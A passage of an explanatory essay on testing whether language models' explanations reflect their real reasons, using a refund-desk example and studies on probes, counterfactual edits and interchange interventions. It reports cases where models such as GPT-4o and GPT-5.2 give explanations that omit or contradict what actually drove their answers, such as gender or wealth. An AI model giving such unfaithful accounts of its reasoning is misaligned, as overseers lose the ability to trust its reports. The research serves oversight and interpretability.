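Whether participants found a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they did not. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

Other studies also find that trust has little to do with the quality of an explanation. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning to which researchers had added errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who agreed and trusted more noticed fewer errors. This could be because readers compare a model's conclusion with their own and stop checking when the two match. Missing an error could also have made people more likely to agree, since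 they had less reason to object.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared several ways of helping people verify an AI's answers. Participants trusted a model-written explanation no more than the source document itself, but those who saw the explanation appeared to trust the AI that had given the answers more. The study suggests that they may have accepted more of the answers and inferred from this that the AI was accurate.

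### When human reasons are a fair standard

A shop might want its refund decisions to rest on the grounds its staff would give, both to be fair to customers and to handle unforeseen cases. Comparing a model's reasons with people's can help with this if other evidence has already established that the explanation of the model is faithful. For example, if tests have shown that reader B decides by the word "damaged", the shop can compare that ground with the employee's and predict which cases B will get wrong.

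Without such evidence, comparing a model's explanation with a human one doesn't show whether the model used the same reasons as people. If the explanations differ, the model may have used the same reasons and described them badly. If they agree, the model may only have learned to write as if it shared people's reasons. Even a real difference in reasons isn't necessarily a fault, as with reader C, who checks the record instead of the rationale.

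Jacovi and colleagues propose a looser standard that does not require proof of faithfulness. They count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a picture of the model that is consistent with what the model does next. People rarely prove that the explanations they give one another are correct, but those explanations are still useful. The weakness of this standard is that it depends on what the reader later sees. Ordinary refunds, for example, would never correct the belief that reader B understands the rationales.

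Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend interactive explanations, which let readers change a suggested cause and see how the model responds. A reader could remove the film review's complaint about length, or replace "Iran" with "Hawaii", and see which change affects the model's answer.

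## Testing a rationale by changing its meaning

Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in a film review tests which words in a case affect the answer. To find out whether a model uses a rationale as its author meant it, we have to edit the rationale and leave the case alone. Deleting the rationale, as critics deleted the instructions from Centaur's text, can show that it affects the answer but not that its meaning does. A fuller test goes as follows:

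1. Before seeing any answers, write down what the rationale implies for this case and for some new ones.
2. Change the meaning of the rationale but keep the wording close, as Schröder and colleagues did when they turned "shame" into "shave" in a moral scenario.
3. Change the wording but keep the meaning.
4. Compare the model's answers with the predictions.

### Three edits at the refund desk

Readers A, B and C all grant the refund for the lamp with the cracked base. The table shows what they do when we edit only the rationale.

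| Rationale | What changed | Reader A (meaning) | Reader B (the word "damaged") | Reader C (the record) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp arrived damaged. | Nothing | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| The lamp was not damaged on arrival. | Meaning | Refuse | Refund | Refund |
| The lamp was cracked when unpacked. | Wording | Refund | Refuse | Refund |
| The lamp arrived intact. | Meaning and key word | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |

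No single edit can tell all three readers apart, because there are only two possible answers and at least two readers must give the same one. Any two of these edits are enough. For example, A refuses a refund for "not damaged" and gives one for "cracked when unpacked", B does the opposite, and C gives a refund for both.

Both kinds of edit are still worth using, because the model may work like a reader nobody has thought of. Suppose reader D looks for "damaged" but refuses the refund if the sentence also contains "not". D treats "not damaged" and "arrived intact" as A does, and differs from A only on "cracked when unpacked". Edits that keep the meaning are not enough by themselves either, since A and C both grant the refund however we phrase the damage.

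The edits need checking too, because they can be ambiguous. "Cracked when unpacked" should mean that the customer opened the box and found a cracked lamp, but someone might think the customer cracked it while unpacking. A model that refused the refund for that reason would be responding to the phrase's meaning rather than to a keyword. Asking a few people to decide the same cases would show whether the edits mean what the tester thinks.

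### When a careful reader ignores the rationale

A model that understands a rationale may still be right to reject it. An experienced employee who reads "The lamp arrived intact" next to a photograph of the lamp's cracked base will probably assume a colleague mixed up two parcels, and will grant the refund. This employee would grant all four refunds in the table, just as reader C does without looking at the rationale. If a model's answers stay the same, it may have ignored the rationale, or understood it and disbelieved it.

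One way to tell these apart is to use a record that omits the item's condition and lists only, for example, what the customer bought and when. The rationale is then the only evidence of damage. The experienced employee answers as A does, granting the refund for "arrived damaged" and "cracked when unpacked" and refusing it for the other two. C refuses all four because the record shows no damage.

Another way is to keep the contradiction but instruct the model to assume the rationale is true. This tests whether the model can follow a rationale when told to, but not whether it normally does. The test with the silent record has a similar limitation, because a model might use the rationale only when it has nothing else to go on. A shop might still find such a model useful, but it could not tell customers that the employee's rationale was the reason for an ordinary decision.

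### Edits that change the answer and edits that don't

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, give an example of an edit that keeps the meaning. Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a script containing a function that takes two numbers, named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, claiming for instance that it ran from 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the function computes, Gemma got the range wrong in only 1 of 30. Gemma had therefore been relying on the original names instead of following the arithmetic.

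The researchers collected 30 responses to each version because a model's responses vary from one run to the next. For their test set, they counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted after any small change to the prompt, such as a story's heroine being renamed from Sarah to Anna. Someone who compared only one response to each version could easily mistake such variation for an effect of the change in meaning.

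A fact can contribute to a decision even if editing it changes nothing, because a decision can have several sufficient reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, either of which is enough to bar it. Gemma-4-12B correctly cited the assets to explain the refusal, but the family would still be refused if it reduced its assets and reapplied. A tester who changed only the assets would wrongly conclude that they had played no part.

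To reverse a decision that has several independent reasons, an edit has to change at least one fact in each reason. Arunkumar V checked every possible case in simplified versions of seven rule systems, including food assistance and student aid. In six of them, for at least 95% of the refusals with several independent reasons, the applicant could not change the outcome by fixing just one reason. This problem can affect any test that changes one fact at a time. It is worse with a language model's own decisions, because they have no written rules from which to work out all the reasons.

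### Predicting other answers from an explanation

Testers can also leave the explanation unchanged and check whether it predicts the model's answers to other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, it should also answer that penguins can fly. That answer would be false, but the explanation would have predicted it correctly.

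The model answers the new questions without its earlier explanation in the input. The method therefore tests whether an explanation describes the model's behaviour, whereas the refund edits test how a model uses a rationale it is given.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions and explain their answers. Language models then wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation. For the yes/no questions, people judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers discarded questions for which it implied none and defined precision as

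precision = questions where the model gave the implied answer / questions with an implied answer

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is not commonly eaten there. That explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it was not.

Precision on yes/no questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was similar whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01). To test the measure, the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect an explanation that doesn't fit the model.

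A mismatch can occur even when the explanation describes the model correctly. Suppose a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, but the model answers "no" when asked whether pigs can. It may be applying the rule consistently but classifying pigs as non-omnivores. Chen and colleagues told annotators to fill such gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because checking the model's background information for every question would take too long. Their precision figures therefore depend partly on whether that information matches what the annotators believe.

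High precision can be misleading as well. If a model usually gets simple facts right, an observer can predict its answers without any explanation. Newer studies, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore compare the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation, as Hase and colleagues did. The observer sees the model's original answer both times. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the difference into a score:

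gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the errors, so the gain is 0.25. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on short profiles of patients, employees or bank customers. Each new question was another real profile that differed from the original in at most two features. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with gains of 0.11 to 0.37.

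The researchers also tried explanations written by other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model, beyond sensible reasons anyone could have given for the answer. However, most of the observers' errors remained.

The observers in that study were language models, which can predict a classifier's output without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, using test sets in which the classifier was wrong half the time. An observer that always chose the correct category would score 50%. But observers that had seen only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared at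 least 40% of the classifiers' errors (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Explanations usually raised the scores only slightly.

Hiding the category names created a different problem, because an "explanation" that only named the category then beat all the real methods. It revealed which category each anonymous label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline, using several observers, and testing mainly on the classifier's errors.

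*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to new questions, but that the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers had constructed those questions. Observers tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer, and explanations reduced this tendency. Explanations would therefore look less useful in a test where the model's answer rarely changes than in one where it often does.

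### Cited concepts and influential concepts

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the facts that a model's explanations mention with the facts that change its answers. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, though none of the explanations mentioned gender.

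Their method applies this idea to every "concept" in a question, such as the candidates' ages or a patient's blood pressure. Another language model lists the concepts and rewrites the question with one of them removed or changed. For each concept, the researchers estimate two numbers:

- The effect is the average of D(answers after the change ‖ answers before). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities of the answers stay the same and grows as they move apart.
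- The mention rate is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason.

Faithfulness is the correlation between these numbers across the concepts in a question. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. One man asked for help with measurements while the other checked the oven. The model had to choose who was "generally incompetent" or answer that it was impossible to tell.

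| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mention rate | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

GPT-4o almost always answered that it was impossible to tell, explaining that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, so ambiguity was not its only reason for declining to choose. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught it to avoid judging people when their social group is mentioned. Its faithfulness score on this question was −0.34. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though it also hardly ever mentioned wealth, so explanations can score well despite leaving out something important.

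Over 30 questions of this kind, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical questions it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for the highest score). The individual findings are more useful than the ranking. In a case about a young woman who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had little effect.

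The method shows which facts matter but not how the model uses them. A model that cited a candidate's experience as an advantage but counted it as a drawback could get a perfect score, because neither number records the direction of the effect. Changing one concept at a time can also miss facts that matter only in combination, as in the housing case. Mayne and colleagues add that some of the breast cancer records they edited with this method made no medical sense.

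### Asking the model which change would matter

A model can also propose the edit itself. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to answer a question and then rewrite it so that their answer would change to a given target. They then gave each model its rewritten question in a fresh conversation. On film reviews, six of the seven models gave the target answer between 84% and 99% of the time. On school maths problems, none of the seven did so more than 13% of the time.

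In one problem, someone fills a box with jelly beans until it weighs 2 pounds, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and finally adds gummy worms until the weight doubles. A Llama model correctly answered 16. When asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first weight to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

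Failures like this are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because the task also requires the model to design a problem with a particular solution and then solve it without writing out any steps. The effect of context is more revealing. When the models could still see the earlier conversation, which included the target, they gave the target as their answer on 17% to 86% of the maths problems. The conversation doesn't change the answer to the rewritten problem, so the models were probably repeating the number they had seen. Such a test should therefore use a fresh conversation.

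A successful edit may also tell us little. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that frontier models' edits nearly always changed the answer but were far larger than necessary. For example, suppose a patient's blood pressure is 180 and the model's prediction would switch from high to low risk of disease at 170. An edit that lowers the figure to 110 would change the prediction but give a poor idea of where the threshold lies. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the edits changed the answer less reliably.

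### Newly defined words

Familiar words make it hard to tell whether a model is using a rationale's meaning or the words' usual associations, so a test can use invented words instead. The refund desk could tell the model that "tovish" means damaged on arrival and "merrid" means intact on arrival, and then give it the rationale "The lamp is tovish." A second version swaps the two definitions. The rationale is unchanged and both prompts contain exactly the same words, but the rationale now has the opposite meaning. If the record doesn't mention damage, a model that uses the definitions should grant the refund in the first version and refuse it in the second. A model that only checks whether certain words are present would give the same answer both times.

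Similar experiments swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" in worked examples, and some larger models followed the new labels. But passing such a test shows only that a model can follow a definition when the task requires it. The model might still respond to the usual associations of the word "damaged" when the rationale contains it.

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) applies the same idea to physics, using simulated worlds with altered physical laws. A model has to find the altered law and predict what will happen. In five worlds with an unusual law of drag, the model predicted accurately every time but identified the correct law only once. In five worlds with an altered law of gravity, it identified the law four times but made accurate long-range predictions only once. The researchers had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, so the rates mean little. But the results suggest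 a test should check both whether a model can state a rule and whether its answers follow from it.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) studied models that can state a rule but not apply it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly just façades. When asked to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, GPT-4o correctly answered that alternate lines rhyme. It then failed to complete a poem in that scheme, but when asked, it recognised that its words did not rhyme.

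The paper offers a theory of why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. Because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, an examiner can choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, such that any person who answers them all correctly must have the interpretation f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its f differs from f*.

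Suppose every employee at the refund desk either read rationales properly or refunded everything. A single kettle that arrived intact would be enough to test them, but reader B would pass too. The paper concludes that human exams are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is stronger than necessary, because an exam also works if it happens to catch the misunderstandings that models have and people don't.

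Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts, and the published failure rates are 0.55 for judging whether something was an example, 0.40 for producing an example and 0.40 for editing one.

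For the first of these, the researchers doubled the error rate for judging examples so that guessing would score 1, which means the models got about 28% of those questions wrong. The paper describes doubling only that rate, so 40% seems to be the real error rate for the other two tasks. But *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three numbers and suggests that the doubling makes them look worse.

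The post's stronger objection is that the study did not test people. Students often memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in humans. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the mistakes they found, but they support this only with examples. The critic, however, doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

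The researchers anticipated the objection that one definition is too little evidence. In another analysis, they also required correct answers to several questions about examples, which only modestly improved the models' chances of answering ten more questions without a mistake. But that standard is demanding, because a model that was right 90% of the time would meet it in only about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰) if its errors were independent.

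A failure to apply a concept can also have causes other than misunderstanding it. Someone who knows what a haiku is may miscount the syllables, and a model that works with written text may handle rhymes poorly because they depend on sound. Concluding from such errors alone that a model lacks the concept would be anthropocentric bias. Better evidence comes from asking a model to produce an example and then asking it separately whether the example is valid. Models tested this way contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases, with rates ranging from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Some models therefore apply concepts inconsistently, although the test doesn't show whether the error was in the example or the judgement.

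There seems to be no published rerun of the study with 2026 models, but some newer models still state a principle and then act against it. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. For GPT-5.2, 7.7% of explanations misled all five observers, compared with about 15% for the weakest model in the study. These rates are not comparable with the potemkin rates because the tasks are different. GPT-5.2 may have understood its principle but decided on other grounds, such as the victims' gender.

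## Testing for the intended meaning inside the model

Editing a rationale cannot always show whether a model did not use it or processed it but treated it as false, and it tests only the wordings that someone thought to try. Evidence from inside the model can reduce both problems, because a proposed account of the model's procedure must then match its intermediate steps as well as its answers.

A model's internal state is a long list of unlabelled numbers. To justify calling some of them "damaged", researchers have to find out which rationales produce those numbers and which answers change when they alter them, so they still need to observe the model's behaviour.

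### Reading a fact from internal states

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal states. To build one for the refund desk, we would run the model on several hundred rationales, save its state at one layer each time, and label each state "damaged" or "intact" according to what the rationale means. We would then train the probe to predict the labels from the saved states alone. If it succeeds on new cases, the states must contain information that correlates with damage.

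If all the rationales labelled "damaged" contain that word, the probe may be detecting the word rather than information about damage. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes a similar failure. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier to recognise true statements from a model's internal states, using only affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated ones. A test of the refund probe should therefore include rationales such as "not damaged on arrival" and "cracked when unpacked".

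Even if a probe reads the right fact from a model, the model may not use that fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a tiny network that takes a number x and stores it in three units as (x, 0, x). Its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, which equals x. A probe could read x perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit would not change the output.

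A language model can also contain the information it needs for a task and still give the wrong answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. The researchers then trained a probe on the model's internal states and tested it on arguments with logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. The probe reached an AUC of 0.964, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96.4% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

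Most of this information also reached the model's output. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible word a score. The lead of "yes" over "no" tended to be larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887, but "yes" was ahead in all 1,200 cases. Accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers counted an answer as "yes" only if the lead exceeded a threshold they had chosen using other arguments. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because "yes" was then ahead in only about half of the cases.

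The model could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones, even though its answers did not show it. But this does not show that it followed all the arguments. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, so much of the signal reflected how plausible a conclusion sounds by itself. The premises mattered most when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped. For these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

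Probes found hidden knowledge on only some tasks. When the task was to check an ant's final position after four to six moves on a grid, the probe scored only 0.581. Larger models did not have the small model's problem, and Qwen3-4B answered 93.2% of the logic questions correctly. When models had to write conclusions instead of checking them, simple features of the visible text, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better. A probe's score therefore means little unless it is compared with how well the visible text and the model's own output scores predict correctness.

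### Copying a state between refund cases

An interchange intervention tests whether a state affects the answer by copying it from one run of the model into another. To see how this works at the refund desk, suppose the shop now grants a refund only if the item arrived damaged and the customer asked within 30 days. The record gives the number of days, and only the rationale describes the item's condition. We propose that the model works in two steps:

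1. It turns the rationale into a "damaged?" variable, which is either yes or no.
2. It grants the refund if "damaged?" is yes and the customer asked on time.

A lamp arrived damaged, but the customer waited 60 days to ask for a refund, so the model refuses. A kettle arrived intact and the customer asked after three days, so the model also refuses. We record the internal state that we think represents whether the item is damaged in the lamp's run, and use it to replace the corresponding state in the kettle's run. If we are right, the model should combine the lamp's damage with the kettle's three days and grant a refund. Both original answers were refusals, so a refund can't be a copy of either.

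The table shows what the model should do after each of four such swaps if the copied state holds "damaged?", holds the final decision, or has no effect.

| Case we alter | Case we copy from | State holds "damaged?" | State holds the decision | State has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, on time | Damaged, late | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |
| Intact, on time | Damaged, on time | Refund | Refund | Refuse |
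| Damaged, on time | Intact, on time | Refuse | Refuse | Refund |
| Damaged, late | Damaged, on time | Refuse | Refund | Refuse |

Interchange accuracy is the share of these altered runs in which the model's answer matches the prediction. With four kinds of case, there are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to choose one to alter and one to copy from. If the model gives the predicted answer in 14 of the 16 runs, interchange accuracy is 14/16, or 0.875.

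This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who had found the wrong state could easily score 0.75. If the copied state had no effect, the model would keep its original answer, which matches the prediction in 12 of the 16 runs. If the state held the final decision, the model's answer would also match the prediction in 12 runs. The useful runs are those in which the hypotheses predict different answers.

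The test should also vary the wording. If the state holds the rationale's meaning, copying it from "The lamp was cracked when unpacked" should make the model treat the kettle as damaged, and copying it from "The lamp was not damaged on arrival" should not. A state that only encodes the word "damaged" would have the opposite effect in both cases.

### Finding the state to copy

We have assumed so far that we know where the model holds "damaged?". In practice, the variable may be spread over thousands of numbers that also help to represent other things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and answers yes only if both are 1. It can stand for the refund rule if one input means "damaged" and the other "on time". Its two internal units are

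h₁ = 0.94 × damaged − 0.34 × on time

h₂ = 0.34 × damaged + 0.94 × on time

and it grants the refund if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8.

For an on-time request to refund an intact kettle, the units are −0.34 and 0.94, which sum to 0.60, so the network refuses. For an on-time request to refund a damaged lamp, they are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so it grants the refund. If we copy h₁ from the lamp to the kettle, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the network still refuses, although we predicted a refund. The prediction fails because both units mix the two conditions. Rotating the axes by 20 degrees separates them, so one new coordinate equals "damaged" and the other equals "on time". Copying the "damaged" coordinate then gives the predicted answer every time.

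Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training, without changing the model's own weights. It repeats these steps over many pairs of cases:

1. Run the model on both cases and save the two states.
2. Rotate both states, copy the first k coordinates from one to the other, and rotate the result back.
3. Let the model finish from the altered state and compare its answer with the predicted one.
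4. Adjust the rotation slightly to make the predicted answer more likely.

If h is the state we alter, s is the state we copy from, and the columns of Q are the k directions that matter, the new state is

h′ = h + QQᵀ(s − h)

The version in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, learns only these k directions and not the full rotation.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used an extension of the method to study how a model follows an instruction much like a refund rule. They told Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, to say yes only if an item cost between two given prices, such as $1.30 and $8.55. They then compared four hypotheses about what Alpaca computes before it answers.

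| Proposed intermediate step | Highest interchange accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 |
| The two limits, held together as an interval | 0.72 |

All four procedures give the right answer for every price, so checking Alpaca's answers could not have distinguished them. Random rotations scored about 0.50 for the top two hypotheses and 0.60 for the other two, which makes the difference between the two pairs clearer. The states also carried over to new instructions. A rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 worked just as well with $2.51 and $5.51, and rotations learned with "yes" and "no" still scored 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False".

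This is good evidence that Alpaca used the instruction roughly as its writers meant it, by comparing the price with the limits. Interchange accuracy was still 0.71 on the questions it answered wrongly, so it seems to have made the same comparison there. But the method can only compare hypotheses that someone has proposed. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers had tried only a few candidates by hand and that the number of possible algorithms is vast.

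### Copied states that mislead

Makelov and colleagues warn that a search for internal states that change a model's answer can find one that the model does not normally use. Their example is a network with three units, whose output is twice the second unit plus the third. The units are (1, 0, 1) when the input x is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x is 5. Copying the third unit from the run with x = 5 into the run with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Copying along the direction halfway between the first two units also changes the output to 5, because the units become (3, 2, 1) and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit never affects the output and the second is normally always 0, but copying along this direction turns the difference in the first unit into a change in the second.

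They found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using sentences like "Mary and John were in the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers looked for a state that holds the order of the names, and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell when they copied that state. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger reduction means the model prefers the wrong name. They compared a direction in one processing layer with a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

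| What they copied | Processing layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later steps do not read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

When Makelov and colleagues removed a part of each direction that should not have mattered, the direction in the processing layer lost most of its effect. The one in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect, so they accept it as a state the model really uses.

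The developers of distributed alignment search disagree with the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they point out that copying the direction in the processing layer changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. They also show that the check can reject a good direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the number, but removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output changes the result of copying from 5 to 1.8.

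Makelov and colleagues also used such directions to change a model's answers about facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was learned from a single pair of facts, so it may just force one answer. They recommend learning a direction from many examples and testing it on others.

This is good advice, and the score of 4.2% should have been a warning. But in the three-unit network, the misleading direction has an interchange accuracy of 100%, so a high score does not rule out the problem. Wu and colleagues would call this a real fact about how the network can work. At the refund desk, though, we want to know whether the model ordinarily uses the rationale, so showing that we could make it do so is not enough.

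### Matching almost any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations as mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network with perfect interchange accuracy, under certain assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different states, that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer, and that the network solves the task. Roughly speaking, an unrestricted mapping could identify the two cases from their states, compute the predicted answer and output a state that produces it. The mapping would then be applying the refund rule, with the network only passing on the result.

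The problem also occurs in practice. Sutter and colleagues used flexible mappings to match an algorithm for the Mary and John task to language models with random weights. Interchange accuracy reached 100%, even though these models had learned nothing.

Testing the mapping on new material partly addresses this problem, because the proof does not guarantee that anyone can learn such a mapping from limited data or that a learned one will work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping with one set of names and tested it with another, interchange accuracy was low. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained model. Wu and colleagues did this in the Alpaca study and got at most 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the more common answer. That result fell to 0% when they changed the instructions.

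Allowing only rotations also helps. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the results for rotations followed the models' real performance much more closely than those for flexible mappings. But there is evidence that networks hold some information in forms that a rotation can't isolate, so a search limited to rotations may miss a state that matters. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. For the refund model, a positive result from a rotation that also works on new items and wordings would be fairly convincing, much more so than a negative result.

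### Names for internal states

A state can pass these tests even if we have named it wrongly. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". They found a state that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, for instance that every taxi is a car, and its interchange accuracy was 100%. But they could split this state almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT had stored the words side by side and presumably computed the relation later. Similarly, a state that we call "damaged?" might hold only the words "lamp" and "cracked", and later layers might compute what they mean.

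Some developers try to build named concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first scores a fixed list of these concepts, then computes its answer from those scores alone. For example, a refund model might give each case a score between 0 and 1 for "damaged" and another for "on time". But if the developers train both stages together to match past decisions, the scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Researchers call this leakage.

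Suppose the staff used to refund damaged items for regular customers even when they asked late. The model might learn to score damaged items 0.99 for regular customers and 0.90 for everyone else, then use the difference to decide late cases. If we rounded the scores to yes or no, "damaged" would be right every time, so checking its accuracy would not reveal that the score leaks whether the customer is a regular. Setting the score to exactly 1 for all damaged items would reveal the leak, because some of the decisions would change.

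The names researchers give to parts of an ordinary model need similar checks. In a study cited by Wu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of individual neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found that neurons whose activity correlated strongly with a concept could have little or no effect on the model's predictions, even in tasks that used the concept.

Several names for an internal state may also fit the same examples. Friedman and Duede point out that a probe for truth might be detecting what experts widely believe, since the two usually coincide. In research on models that predict moves in the board game Othello, results changed a great deal when researchers described the board in terms of whose turn it was instead of black and white. At the refund desk, a "damaged?" state might track whether the employee sympathises with the customer. We could test this with a rationale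 that expresses sympathy but reports no damage, such as "Sadly for this poor customer, the lamp arrived intact."

Friedman and Duede argue that some differences show up only in behaviour across many situations. For example, a person may accept a claim as good enough to act on without believing it, and become more cautious when more is at stake. Finding the claim inside a model with a probe does not show whether the model accepts it or believes it. They want researchers to combine internal tools with observations of how a model behaves as its circumstances change.

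Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, prefer to give machine concepts new names. They discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI model whose activity tracked fairly well how positive or negative a text was. They would call its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Other machine concepts may have no human counterpart. Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters, so people can learn at least some such concepts.

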